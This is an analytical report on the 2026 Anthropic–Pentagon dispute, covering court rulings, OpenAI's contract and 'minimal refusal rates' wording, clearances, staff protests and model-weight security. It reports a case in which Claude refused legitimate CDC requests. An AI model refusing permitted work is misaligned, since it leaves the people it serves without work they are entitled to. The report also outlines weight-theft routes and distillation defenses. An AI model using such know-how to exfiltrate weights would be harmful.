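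Lin also held that the government had violated due process by imposing the penalties before the company could respond. Anthropic earned little from its Pentagon agreement, but it estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and more than a hundred business customers had contacted it in alarm. Lin set aside the § 3252 designation and blocked both the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

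### The appeals court's reading of "manipulate" and "deny"

The D.C. Circuit had signaled caution in April, when it declined to suspend the other designation during the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having a court manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war.

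Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. They had to decide whether a company that openly restricts its own product creates a "supply chain risk" under the 2018 law. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, sets out the majority's definitions. To "manipulate" is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to "deny" is "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive or concealment, and Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as saying that the statute "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, Anthropic's ordinary, published practice fits the statute. The company manipulates the product's design by training Claude to turn down certain tasks, and it denies users a function when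 Claude turns down their request.

The majority also answered the argument that Anthropic cannot change a deployed model. It reasoned that the Pentagon will need new versions, since it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes each version in training. The judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin's order describes one case in which Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The majority still took seriously the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as Reuters reported in Defense News, and of military operations failing as a result.

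The majority found a risk and deferred to Hegseth on the remedy. They held that he could cut ties with Anthropic completely instead of examining every contractor's every use of Claude. They also held that any failure to give Anthropic earlier notice did no harm, because the company had since made its case to the Pentagon and lost. On free speech, they found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for advocating AI regulation. "It is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the competing risks, they wrote (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

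Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the neighboring terms, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers only subversive acts carried out by deception. In her view, the legislative history also showed that Congress had worried about "nefarious actors". She thought the majority's definition was too broad, because under it a contractor willing and able to enforce its contract would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. She added, as Bot Mutiny reports, that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

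The statute's wording partly supports the majority. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where the older law had "an adversary", and it applied "maliciously" to only one of the verbs. But Henderson is right about the consequences. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so all of them "manipulate" their products in this sense, and the definition no longer distinguishes a saboteur from a company with a safety policy. The remaining limit is that exclusion must be necessary, and the majority gave Hegseth wide latitude on that question.

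The difference in wording explains part of the conflict between the courts. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in § 3252. But the wording does not explain why the courts disagreed about motive. Both considered the same dispute, and Lin saw punishment for speech while Katsas saw a failed contract negotiation. However, Lin was also judging the government-wide ban and the order against private dealings, which are much harder to explain as purchasing decisions.

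Together, the rulings keep Claude out of Pentagon systems and contractors' defense work, but leave civilian agencies and contractors' other business open to Anthropic. On October 13, the company asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full appeals court. It argued that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians backed the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

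In the legal publication Lawfare, Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when the record in Congress points to a narrower purpose. Morse (2026), in Lawfare's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November and recorded no settlement.

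### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes" but still claimed three red lines, against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. OpenAI also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk and asked it to offer every developer the same terms.

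The two commitments fit together because the contract takes most of its limits from existing rules. The military may not let the system direct autonomous weapons by itself if "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause imposes no limit where none of these requires human control, and the Pentagon itself writes the Department policy. Its current directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and rigorous testing, but does not ban autonomous weapons. The original passage on surveillance also relies on existing rules. It lists the Fourth Amendment and several statutes and orders and, consistent with them, bars "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.

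Critics therefore say the red lines add little. The Intercept concluded that the wording allows any use the government considers legal. Bloomberg observed that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to preserve "human responsibility for the use of force" closely follows existing Pentagon policy and is less strict than Anthropic's limit. Amodei, a competitor with an obvious interest, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a staff memo that leaked in March.

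OpenAI responds that the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so loosening them later would not affect the contract. The published wording supports this in one place, where it gives the date of the weapons directive, January 25, 2023. The other references are undated, and "applicable law" could just as well mean the law at the time of use. The unpublished part of the contract may contain a clause that settles this.

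On March 2, OpenAI announced additions to the text that bar the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by buying personal data. This goes further than the first version, because agencies can buy location records and similar data from commercial brokers without the court order needed to demand them from a telephone company. But the ban covers only "deliberate" tracking, and Amodei had warned about accidental tracking, in which a model gathers more about Americans than anyone asked it to.

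OpenAI relies more on its cloud-only deployment than on wording, because it thinks a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. Bloomberg points out that a cloud network can potentially run automated decision systems too, though such a network is easier to cut off. OpenAI's models were already part of a Pentagon prize challenge on drone swarms, in which they were to turn spoken commands into digital instructions. The company said this complied with its policy.

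The published contract adds almost nothing to the Pentagon's existing rules on weapons, though it does add something to those on surveillance. Beyond that, OpenAI's limits depend on which requests its models and screening programs block.

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

Through its lawsuit, The Intercept obtained a version of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon labeled "P00003". This version required the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models "designed for national security use cases" that have "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both parties signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a version with the same label.

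OpenAI says it never accepted the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document was probably an earlier Pentagon draft and that the Pentagon removed the wording when OpenAI rejected it. The outlet had asked only for final, signed contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer at first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation, and days later said the document "was not the final version". A Pentagon official suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" and promised an explanation, but then stopped replying. The Pentagon eventually said that the phrase appears in no "active" contract with OpenAI.

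By OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever signed such a text. The reversals look bad, but a disorganized records office could also explain them, and the Pentagon could settle the question by releasing the signed version. The Intercept is separately suing OpenAI over copyright, so its framing calls for some caution, although the documents it quotes came from the government.

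Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute took the phrase to mean "little or no safeguards". That may be too strong. A model could answer nearly everything an intelligence analyst asks and still refuse to help track Americans, since such requests might be a tiny share of the total. But an engineer whose target is a low refusal rate has a reason to remove refusals wherever they occur, because the rate counts foolish and important refusals equally.

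### Which limits survive "all lawful purposes"

A developer can restrict a military customer through contract terms, through the model's refusals, or by withdrawing its service. The clause affects each differently.

The clause weakens contract terms most, because a promise not to do something lawful contradicts it. The terms that remain mostly restate the law. OpenAI's ban on using purchased data shows that the Pentagon will sometimes accept more, at least when it can describe the addition as a clarification. Even a strong term is hard to enforce on a classified network. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, so it would have learned of a breach only if somebody had told it.

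On paper, permission to use a model for any lawful purpose still leaves room for refusals, because it does not oblige the model to perform every task. OpenAI relies on this when it claims "full discretion" over its safety stack. The Pentagon can guard against refusals by writing a refusal rate into the contract, or by testing a model and declining to install it. Since September 25, developers have also had to consider the appeals court's view that refusals built in during training can themselves make a product a security risk.

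Withdrawal is the bluntest of these means, and the clause still allows it. OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the government broke the terms, and because it runs the models in the cloud, it may be able to carry this out. Anthropic could decline to supply a new Claude but could not switch off one already installed. The government can also make withdrawal risky for developers. When Trump announced the six-month phase-out, he threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was not helpful during that period.

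### Control over the atomic bomb

The companies and universities that built the atomic bomb had none of these means. Their contracts gave them no say over its use, and the government owned the plants, the materials and the finished weapons. A physicist could resign, but the government would still have the bomb. Britain was the only outside party with a formal veto. Under an agreement of August 1943, Britain and the United States each needed the other's consent to use the weapon against a third country, and Britain consented in July 1945.

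Scientists could advise the government on how to use the bomb. In June 1945 a panel of four of them, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton, reported that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Others in Chicago urged a demonstration first, and in July Leo Szilard gathered about 70 signatures on a petition to Truman, but officials did not pass it on to him. In the 1960s engineers built coded locks into nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorized use, but the state held the codes.

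The restraint that did exist came from inside the government. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 left finished weapons with the civilian AEC unless the president directed it to deliver them to the armed forces. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked President Truman to transfer the stockpile to the armed forces. The service chiefs argued that the forces who would have to use the bombs in an emergency needed to hold them, know their condition and practice with them. AEC chairman David Lilienthal argued for keeping them in civilian hands.

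Truman sided with Lilienthal. According to Lilienthal's journal, Truman told the meeting that "this isn't a military weapon", because it killed women, children and unarmed people. He said the country had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. Forrestal wrote in his diary that Truman also did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop an atomic bomb.

Truman and Hegseth would have agreed that elected leaders, not suppliers, should decide how to use a weapon. Truman also wanted a separate civilian agency to have physical possession of the bomb, so that officers could not use it without the president's order, even if they thought doing so was lawful and urgent. No agency has that role for military AI. Once the Pentagon or its contractors have installed a model, its operators also have possession of it, and the only remaining outside check is whatever limits the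 developer built into it.

By the end of the 1950s, the AEC had lost custody of most of the nuclear stockpile to the military. After the Korean War began in 1950, Truman let the Air Force keep bombs without their nuclear cores at bases overseas, and in April 1951 he transferred nine complete weapons to it. Eisenhower released many more from 1953 on, as the forces spread them among bases and ships for quick use. Early bombs had removable cores that civilians could store separately, but by the late 1950s new designs had the core sealed inside, so the military could not hold the casing without holding the whole weapon. Successive presidents gave up civilian custody by order, without Congress repealing it, mainly because the military argued that it would delay them in an emergency.

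## Staff: clearances, reserve commissions and former officials

Anthropic's executives could not see what the military did with Claude on classified networks. An employee of an AI company can learn much more about such work, but only after the government grants that employee a security clearance. Former officials have joined the companies' boards and staffs, and a few technology executives have become part-time Army officers.

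### How a company and its staff get cleared

A company needs a facility clearance to be eligible for classified work. It can get one only if a government agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, sponsors it for a particular piece of that work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets companies and people for the Pentagon, then examines who owns and runs the company and whether foreigners could influence it. The company's top managers also need personal clearances. Anthropic took 18 months to get its facility clearance.

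The company then puts forward the employees whose jobs require access. They fill in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, relatives, debts, drug use and foreign contacts. Investigators check the answers, and government adjudicators, not the employer, decide whether the person may see Confidential, Secret or Top Secret information. An official said the clearance agency is trying to have AI make "little tiny decisions" in these checks and pass them up to a human (DiMolfetta 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*).

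Even people with a Top Secret clearance can see classified information only if they need it for their job, and they sign a lifelong promise not to disclose it. If an engineer learns in a classified briefing that a model misreads a certain kind of radar image, the engineer isn't allowed to describe the problem to an uncleared colleague who trains the model, even if that colleague could fix it. Such cases are likely because the 2025 prototype agreements provide for classified briefings. OpenAI has promised the Pentagon cleared engineers and safety researchers, but its announcement of the agreement didn't say how many.

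### Foreign-born researchers

With rare exceptions, only American citizens can hold a clearance. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The share who cannot get a clearance is smaller, since some have become citizens and others are Americans who studied abroad. Still, a developer that required clearances for its main research would probably lose the help of many of its best people.

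Export law also covers unclassified work. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on June 30 after two weeks of negotiation. Just Security, citing The Information, reports that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign staff at American labs from frontier models altogether, and that industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order.

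The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued a week before the Commerce letter, took a gentler approach. It directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form security partnerships with "willing" companies, and lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as one form of help. It also orders work on a reserve of AI experts from outside government whom agencies could call on.

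Just Security favors government help with vetting, with checks that depend on each employee's access. Most staff would need only checks of their immigration status and government watch lists. People who test unreleased models for dangerous knowledge would face questions about their foreign ties, and the few who could move model weights would face the closest scrutiny. In California, an applicant can demand a copy of a background report prepared by an outside firm, which makes this vetting awkward for a private employer. Federal vetters could avoid this by keeping sensitive information to themselves and sending the company only a recommendation. But an employee might then lose access to a model because of information that nobody at the company is allowed to see.

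The wartime bomb program was more flexible about nationality than today's clearance rules. The Army needed Enrico Fermi and could make an exception for him. He was still an Italian citizen when he started the first reactor in December 1942.

### Former officials on boards and payrolls

The best-known appointee is Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the NSA and Cyber Command and joined OpenAI's board four months after leaving them. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report on several later appointments. Other officials have moved into policy jobs.

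| Person | Earlier post | Role at the developer | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Nakasone | Head of the NSA and Cyber Command | OpenAI board member | June 2024 |
| Sasha Baker | Acting head of policy at the Pentagon | OpenAI, national-security policy | 2024 |
| Tarun Chhabra | Technology coordinator, National Security Council | Anthropic, national-security policy | 2025 |
| Aristedes Mahairas | FBI, nearly 24 years | OpenAI, global head of corporate security | August 2025 |
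| Roy Blunt | U.S. senator | Anthropic national security advisory council | 2025 |
| David Cohen | Deputy director of the CIA, twice | Anthropic national security advisory council | 2025 |

AI developers have also hired people from defense contractors for sales jobs. Poulson reports that Anthropic hired Steve Sloss, formerly of Palantir, to pitch its models to American intelligence agencies.

Security is the companies' most convincing reason for these hires. Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that people had applied for jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. A former counterintelligence officer knows how a foreign service recruits an agent, which few machine-learning researchers do. Such people also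 know whom to call in Washington, and officials may speak more freely to someone who has kept secrets before.

The same contacts can create a conflict of interest. OpenAI won its $3.5 million training agreement with Cyber Command while Nakasone, the command's former chief, sat on OpenAI's board. The company did not answer when Poulson asked what it had done to manage the conflict. No public evidence links Nakasone to the award, which was tiny next to OpenAI's revenue. Officials who hope for a well-paid job at an AI company may also go easy on it while still in government, which would be very hard to detect.

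Such connections do not guarantee good relations with the government, though. Anthropic had a former deputy director of the CIA on its advisory council when the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk.

### Detachment 201

On June 13, 2025, the Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve. They were Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief; and Bob McGrew, who had earlier led OpenAI's research. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) describes them as part-time senior advisers who would bring in commercial know-how without leaving their careers.

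Members serve at least 112 hours a year, or fourteen eight-hour days, and can work remotely, according to The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers*. Career officers usually need more than a decade to reach the same rank. The Army commissioned a second group on June 10, 2026: Dane Knecht of Cloudflare, Sam Pullara of the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures, and Serkan Piantino, a co-founder of Facebook's AI research group. The Navy plans similar commissions, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit*.

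The first group advised on munitions supply chains, autonomous systems and defenses against drones, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026). Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said in DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) that the group had helped work out how to send software developers to operational units such as the 4th Infantry Division. Asked why civilians could not give the same advice, he said that soldiers respond differently to someone in uniform.

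Military.com spoke to nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides for *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025). They strongly supported bringing in such executives, but nearly all had misgivings about how the Army had done it. Several feared that any later deal with one of the officers' companies would look like favoritism. The ceremony came just after Meta announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril to pursue military contracts, and within days of OpenAI's Pentagon award. MeriTalk reported that the Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Pentagon's inspector general on July 1 to investigate.

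The Army's description of its conflict rules changed over the following year. In June 2025 it said only that the officers would not make purchasing decisions. They did not have to recuse themselves from their companies' dealings with the Pentagon. By June 2026 a spokesman was telling DefenseScoop that they must recuse themselves from "any matter" that affects their financial interests. They also file confidential financial disclosures, take ethics training every year, and have a lawyer review each task. The law bars them from choosing vendors. Miller said Sankar may not work on any AI program as a reservist and has helped manage talent instead.

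These two accounts are compatible, because the rules restrict what the officers do for the Army but leave them free to sell to it in their civilian jobs. The rules look adequate to prevent the crudest abuse, an officer steering a contract to his own firm, but they do less to stop officers from using what they learn. An adviser who hears generals complain about their drones for a year learns what they will want to buy, and he still knows it when he returns to his civilian job. Outsiders also cannot check how well the rules work, because the disclosures are confidential and the Army has not said which officer worked on which project. Sankar reportedly holds Palantir stock and options worth more than $200 million, so even a small advantage for the company could be valuable to him.

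However, the detachment is a weaker tie to frontier AI developers than the publicity suggests. Only Weil worked for one of the four companies with prototype agreements when he joined, and by June 2026 the Army was calling him a former OpenAI executive.

### Letters, resignations and a union

Many employees at the same companies wanted less to do with the military. In late February 2026, as the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic approached, staff at Google and OpenAI circulated an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to keep refusing the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and for "autonomously killing people without human oversight", as quoted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The Decoder reported an early count of 175 signatures from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. By March 10 the total was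 almost 900, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. Separately, more than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote to Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, asking for the same two limits.

Dean and more than 30 other employees of the two companies then signed, in a personal capacity, a court brief supporting Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon deal. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got".

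In April hundreds of Google's AI researchers asked its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified defense work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Their demand was much broader than the February letter's. Four days after Bloomberg's report, the Pentagon named Google among the companies with classified-network agreements.

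Several Google employees then resigned. A director left in June, according to *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026). Alex Turner left Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, after lobbying Dean and others against the deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner recalls senior managers insisting that Google would not give in, and says that nobody evaluated the alternative framework Turner had drafted. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, resigned in October over current military contracts, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a BBC finding that others had left or were preparing to leave.

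None of this stopped a contract. In 2018, by contrast, protests had helped persuade Google not to renew its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. Nolan notes that Amazon and Microsoft took over that work, so even that protest changed only the supplier. By 2026 Google had more reason to resist pressure from its staff. Its rivals were already signing, it had dropped its pledge on weapons the year before, and the government had just punished a company that refused. OpenAI did add wording on surveillance to its agreement on March 2, but it was facing criticism from many directions, and it is unclear how much its own staff contributed to the change.

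Staff at DeepMind in Britain have since sought more lasting influence. On November 12 two unions asked a government arbitration body to trigger a ballot on recognizing them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a report in WIRED. About 1,000 employees would be eligible to join. The company said it had acted in good faith throughout. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that organizers want a contractual right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, especially technology that automates killing. Such a right would let engineers follow their conscience without losing their jobs, but it would stop a project only if the company could not find enough willing replacements.

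### The plan to put Los Alamos in uniform

Two physicists had more success against the Army in early 1943. General Groves and James Conant at first wanted Los Alamos to be a military laboratory with its scientists as commissioned officers, which would make secrecy easier to enforce. Robert Oppenheimer went along with this and took the first steps to become a lieutenant colonel, the rank the Army would give Silicon Valley executives in 2025.

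Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, whom Oppenheimer badly wanted to recruit, objected. Both worked at the radar laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a civilian organization that was already producing equipment for the armed forces. They argued that scientists must be free to contradict the person in charge, which is difficult when that person is a superior officer. They also argued that a chain of command would slow technical decisions and that dividing the staff into officers and civilians would harm it. Oppenheimer warned Conant on February 1 that without a change the men from MIT would stay away and others might reconsider.

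Later that month, Groves and Conant sent Oppenheimer a letter with a two-phase plan as a compromise. The plan put off the commissions until at least January 1, 1944, and nobody who had joined as a civilian would have to accept one. Bacher joined the laboratory, but told Oppenheimer to treat his letter of acceptance as a resignation effective on the day the laboratory became military. Rabi kept working on radar and visited the laboratory as a consultant.

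When January 1944 came, the Army let the scientists remain civilians. The laboratory was working well enough, and if Groves had militarized it, he would have lost at least one of its leading physicists during the race to build the bomb. He also needed commissions less than he had expected, because soldiers guarded the gates, censors read the mail, and the Army supplied drafted technicians who worked beside the civilians under military discipline.

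Rabi and Bacher succeeded where hundreds of signatories in 2026 failed, partly because Groves had almost nobody to replace them with. But they also wanted only to choose how they worked, which the Army could accept, and did not question what the bomb was for. When some 70 scientists did question that in July 1945, by signing Leo Szilard's petition, their petition had no effect. The Google employees wanted a say in how their work was used, which the government had been unwilling to give even to the people who built the bomb.

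### The Oppenheimer hearing

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a more lasting hold over scientists than officers' commissions would have. Before anyone could see Restricted Data, the new legal category of nuclear secrets, the FBI had to investigate their "character, associations, and loyalty." The AEC then had to determine that giving them access would not endanger the country. The rule applied to contractors' employees too, so a university or company could not put a physicist on secret work without the AEC's consent.

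Oppenheimer's case shows how much clearance decisions depend on who makes them. In the 1930s he had many Communist friends and relatives, and Army security officers later distrusted him. In July 1943 Groves ordered them to clear him anyway, because he considered Oppenheimer essential to the project. The AEC reviewed his FBI file in 1947 and let him keep his clearance. He went on to chair its General Advisory Committee, which in 1949 advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb.

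In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets while they investigated. Kenneth Nichols, Groves's wartime deputy and now the AEC's general manager, brought the charges against Oppenheimer. They covered his old associations, a false story he had told security officers about an approach on behalf of the Soviets, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

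A three-man board heard Oppenheimer's case behind closed doors in April and May 1954. His lawyers had no clearances and had to leave the room when witnesses discussed classified matters. The board found him loyal and discreet with secrets but voted 2–1 against restoring his clearance. On June 29, the day before his consulting contract was due to expire, the commissioners agreed by a vote of 4–1. They cited his associations and defects of character, but not his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

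Rabi, who had kept Los Alamos civilian, testified for Oppenheimer. Rabi said that Oppenheimer was only a consultant, so the government could stop asking for his advice if it did not want it. Judge Rita Lin relied on a similar distinction in 2026, when she accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic but not that it could punish the company.

The commissioners had a real argument, since Oppenheimer had lied to security officers and a 1953 executive order had tightened the standard for trusting federal employees. But most of the damaging facts were already in his file in 1947. By 1954 the main changes were in the political climate, his usefulness, and the number of powerful people he had opposed. In 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm voided the decision, citing a flawed process.

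Losing his clearance shut Oppenheimer out of nuclear weapons policy for good, because nearly everything about the subject was secret. An AI researcher who lost a clearance today could still work on the company's ordinary products, where most of the work is. Cryptography may become an exception. The NSA is considering rules that could require government clearances for sensitive AI research on cryptography, according to two people quoted by Reuters and cited in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused such work at the agency's request. It is not known whether the proposals will become formal rules. If they do, a company could need the government's approval to assign its own mathematicians to its own project, even without a government contract.

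## Secrecy and the protection of model weights

Security clearances protect government secrets, but most secrets in AI belong to companies, which decide what to hide and how well to guard it. Anthropic, which has published a good deal about its defenses, does not design them to stop a foreign intelligence service that specifically targets the company. The government has mostly responded with advice and offers of help, whereas in 1946 Congress made a whole field of nuclear knowledge secret by law.

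### What there is to steal

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the nonprofit research organization RAND explained why a thief would want the weights above all. OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million training GPT-4, its 2023 model. Someone with a stolen copy could run it for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) and ignore the developer's rules. The thief would also need the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but might infer it from the weights.

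Training methods are harder to guard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how that make models better. These are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation or by leaving a screen visible. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centers while working with companies in China.

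A competitor can also copy some of a model's ability without breaking in, through distillation, which involves sending the model many questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic considers such an attack successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and produces a real improvement in areas such as coding or hacking, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). To make the transcripts less useful, Anthropic has smaller models paraphrase some of the reasoning that users would otherwise see, a defense it describes as "not yet highly robust".

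Companies hide unreleased results too. These include what a new model can do and, increasingly, what it has discovered.

### RAND's five security levels

For the 2024 study, RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, security firms and government. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, including password cracking, bribery and a military takeover of the building. They sorted attackers into five groups by resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) to match each group. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

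| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, limits on access, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive steps, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defense |
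| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, output limits built into hardware, vetting of investors, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for Top Secret compartmented information, eight layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ in how much priority a state gives to stealing the weights. RAND assumed that a leading agency could carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop. SL5 is meant to stop the handful of operations that the most capable states prioritize.

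The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced states. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to a number of people in the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses about attacks that few people have seen, and RAND offered them as a guide for security teams rather than a certification standard.

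### Why SL5 probably needs government help

RAND concluded that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national-security community. It did not give the reasons, but its requirements for SL5 suggest some.

A company has to defend itself against attack methods it may never have heard of. National-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. Private security teams have to rely mostly on what victims choose to publish, while an agency such as the NSA knows of many unpublished attacks and can test a company's defenses against them.

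SL5 also requires hardware and software from extremely reliable sources, and some of the necessary devices did not exist in 2024. AI developers buy most of their chips and equipment through long international supply chains that they cannot fully inspect. They also struggle to find out whether a job applicant has ties to a foreign intelligence service. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposed a national program covering hardware, software, staff and buildings, so that the country could adopt SL5 if that became strategically important. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to write detailed SL5 requirements for AI data centers.

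Even with government help, protecting the weights would still interfere with a developer's business. Commercial models have to answer requests over the internet all day, and researchers want to work with the weights freely. The scientists at Los Alamos had no customers to serve, so the Army could put the whole laboratory behind a fence.

### What the developers do

Anthropic uses its own scale, called AI Safety Levels (ASL). In May 2025 it applied the third level, ASL-3, for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, although it had not yet determined that the model needed it. The security part of ASL-3 consists of more than 100 controls. One is a two-person rule, under which a second employee must approve any request for access to the weights. Another allows only approved programs to run on employees' computers.

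The company also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This works because the weights are so large. A thief could copy a two-terabyte file in about 27 minutes at ten gigabits per second, but would need eighteen and a half days at ten megabits per second, which would give the security team much longer to notice. Ordinary answers to customers are mostly text and take up little room. Even so, RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, and some thought they would severely harm legitimate work without stopping thieves. Anthropic described its limits as "preliminary" and expected to tighten them over time.

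Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that the ASL-3 standard does not cover state programs that specifically target the company, or insiders with persistent access to systems that process the weights. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic added in its August report that no frontier developer currently meets the bar for stopping such attackers. Anthropic expects protecting the weights to get harder because it is adding data centers run by providers of uneven quality, attackers are gaining better tools, and every obstacle to distillation makes stealing the weights more attractive.

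By October 2026 Anthropic had built a prototype of its main research systems under "extreme security practices" to measure how much they would slow the work, although it had not focused on matching physical security. In May the company had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but it now plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. It has set July 1, 2027, as the target for a broad set of other security improvements, but it also thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If both dates hold, the weights could become much more valuable several months before those improvements are in place.

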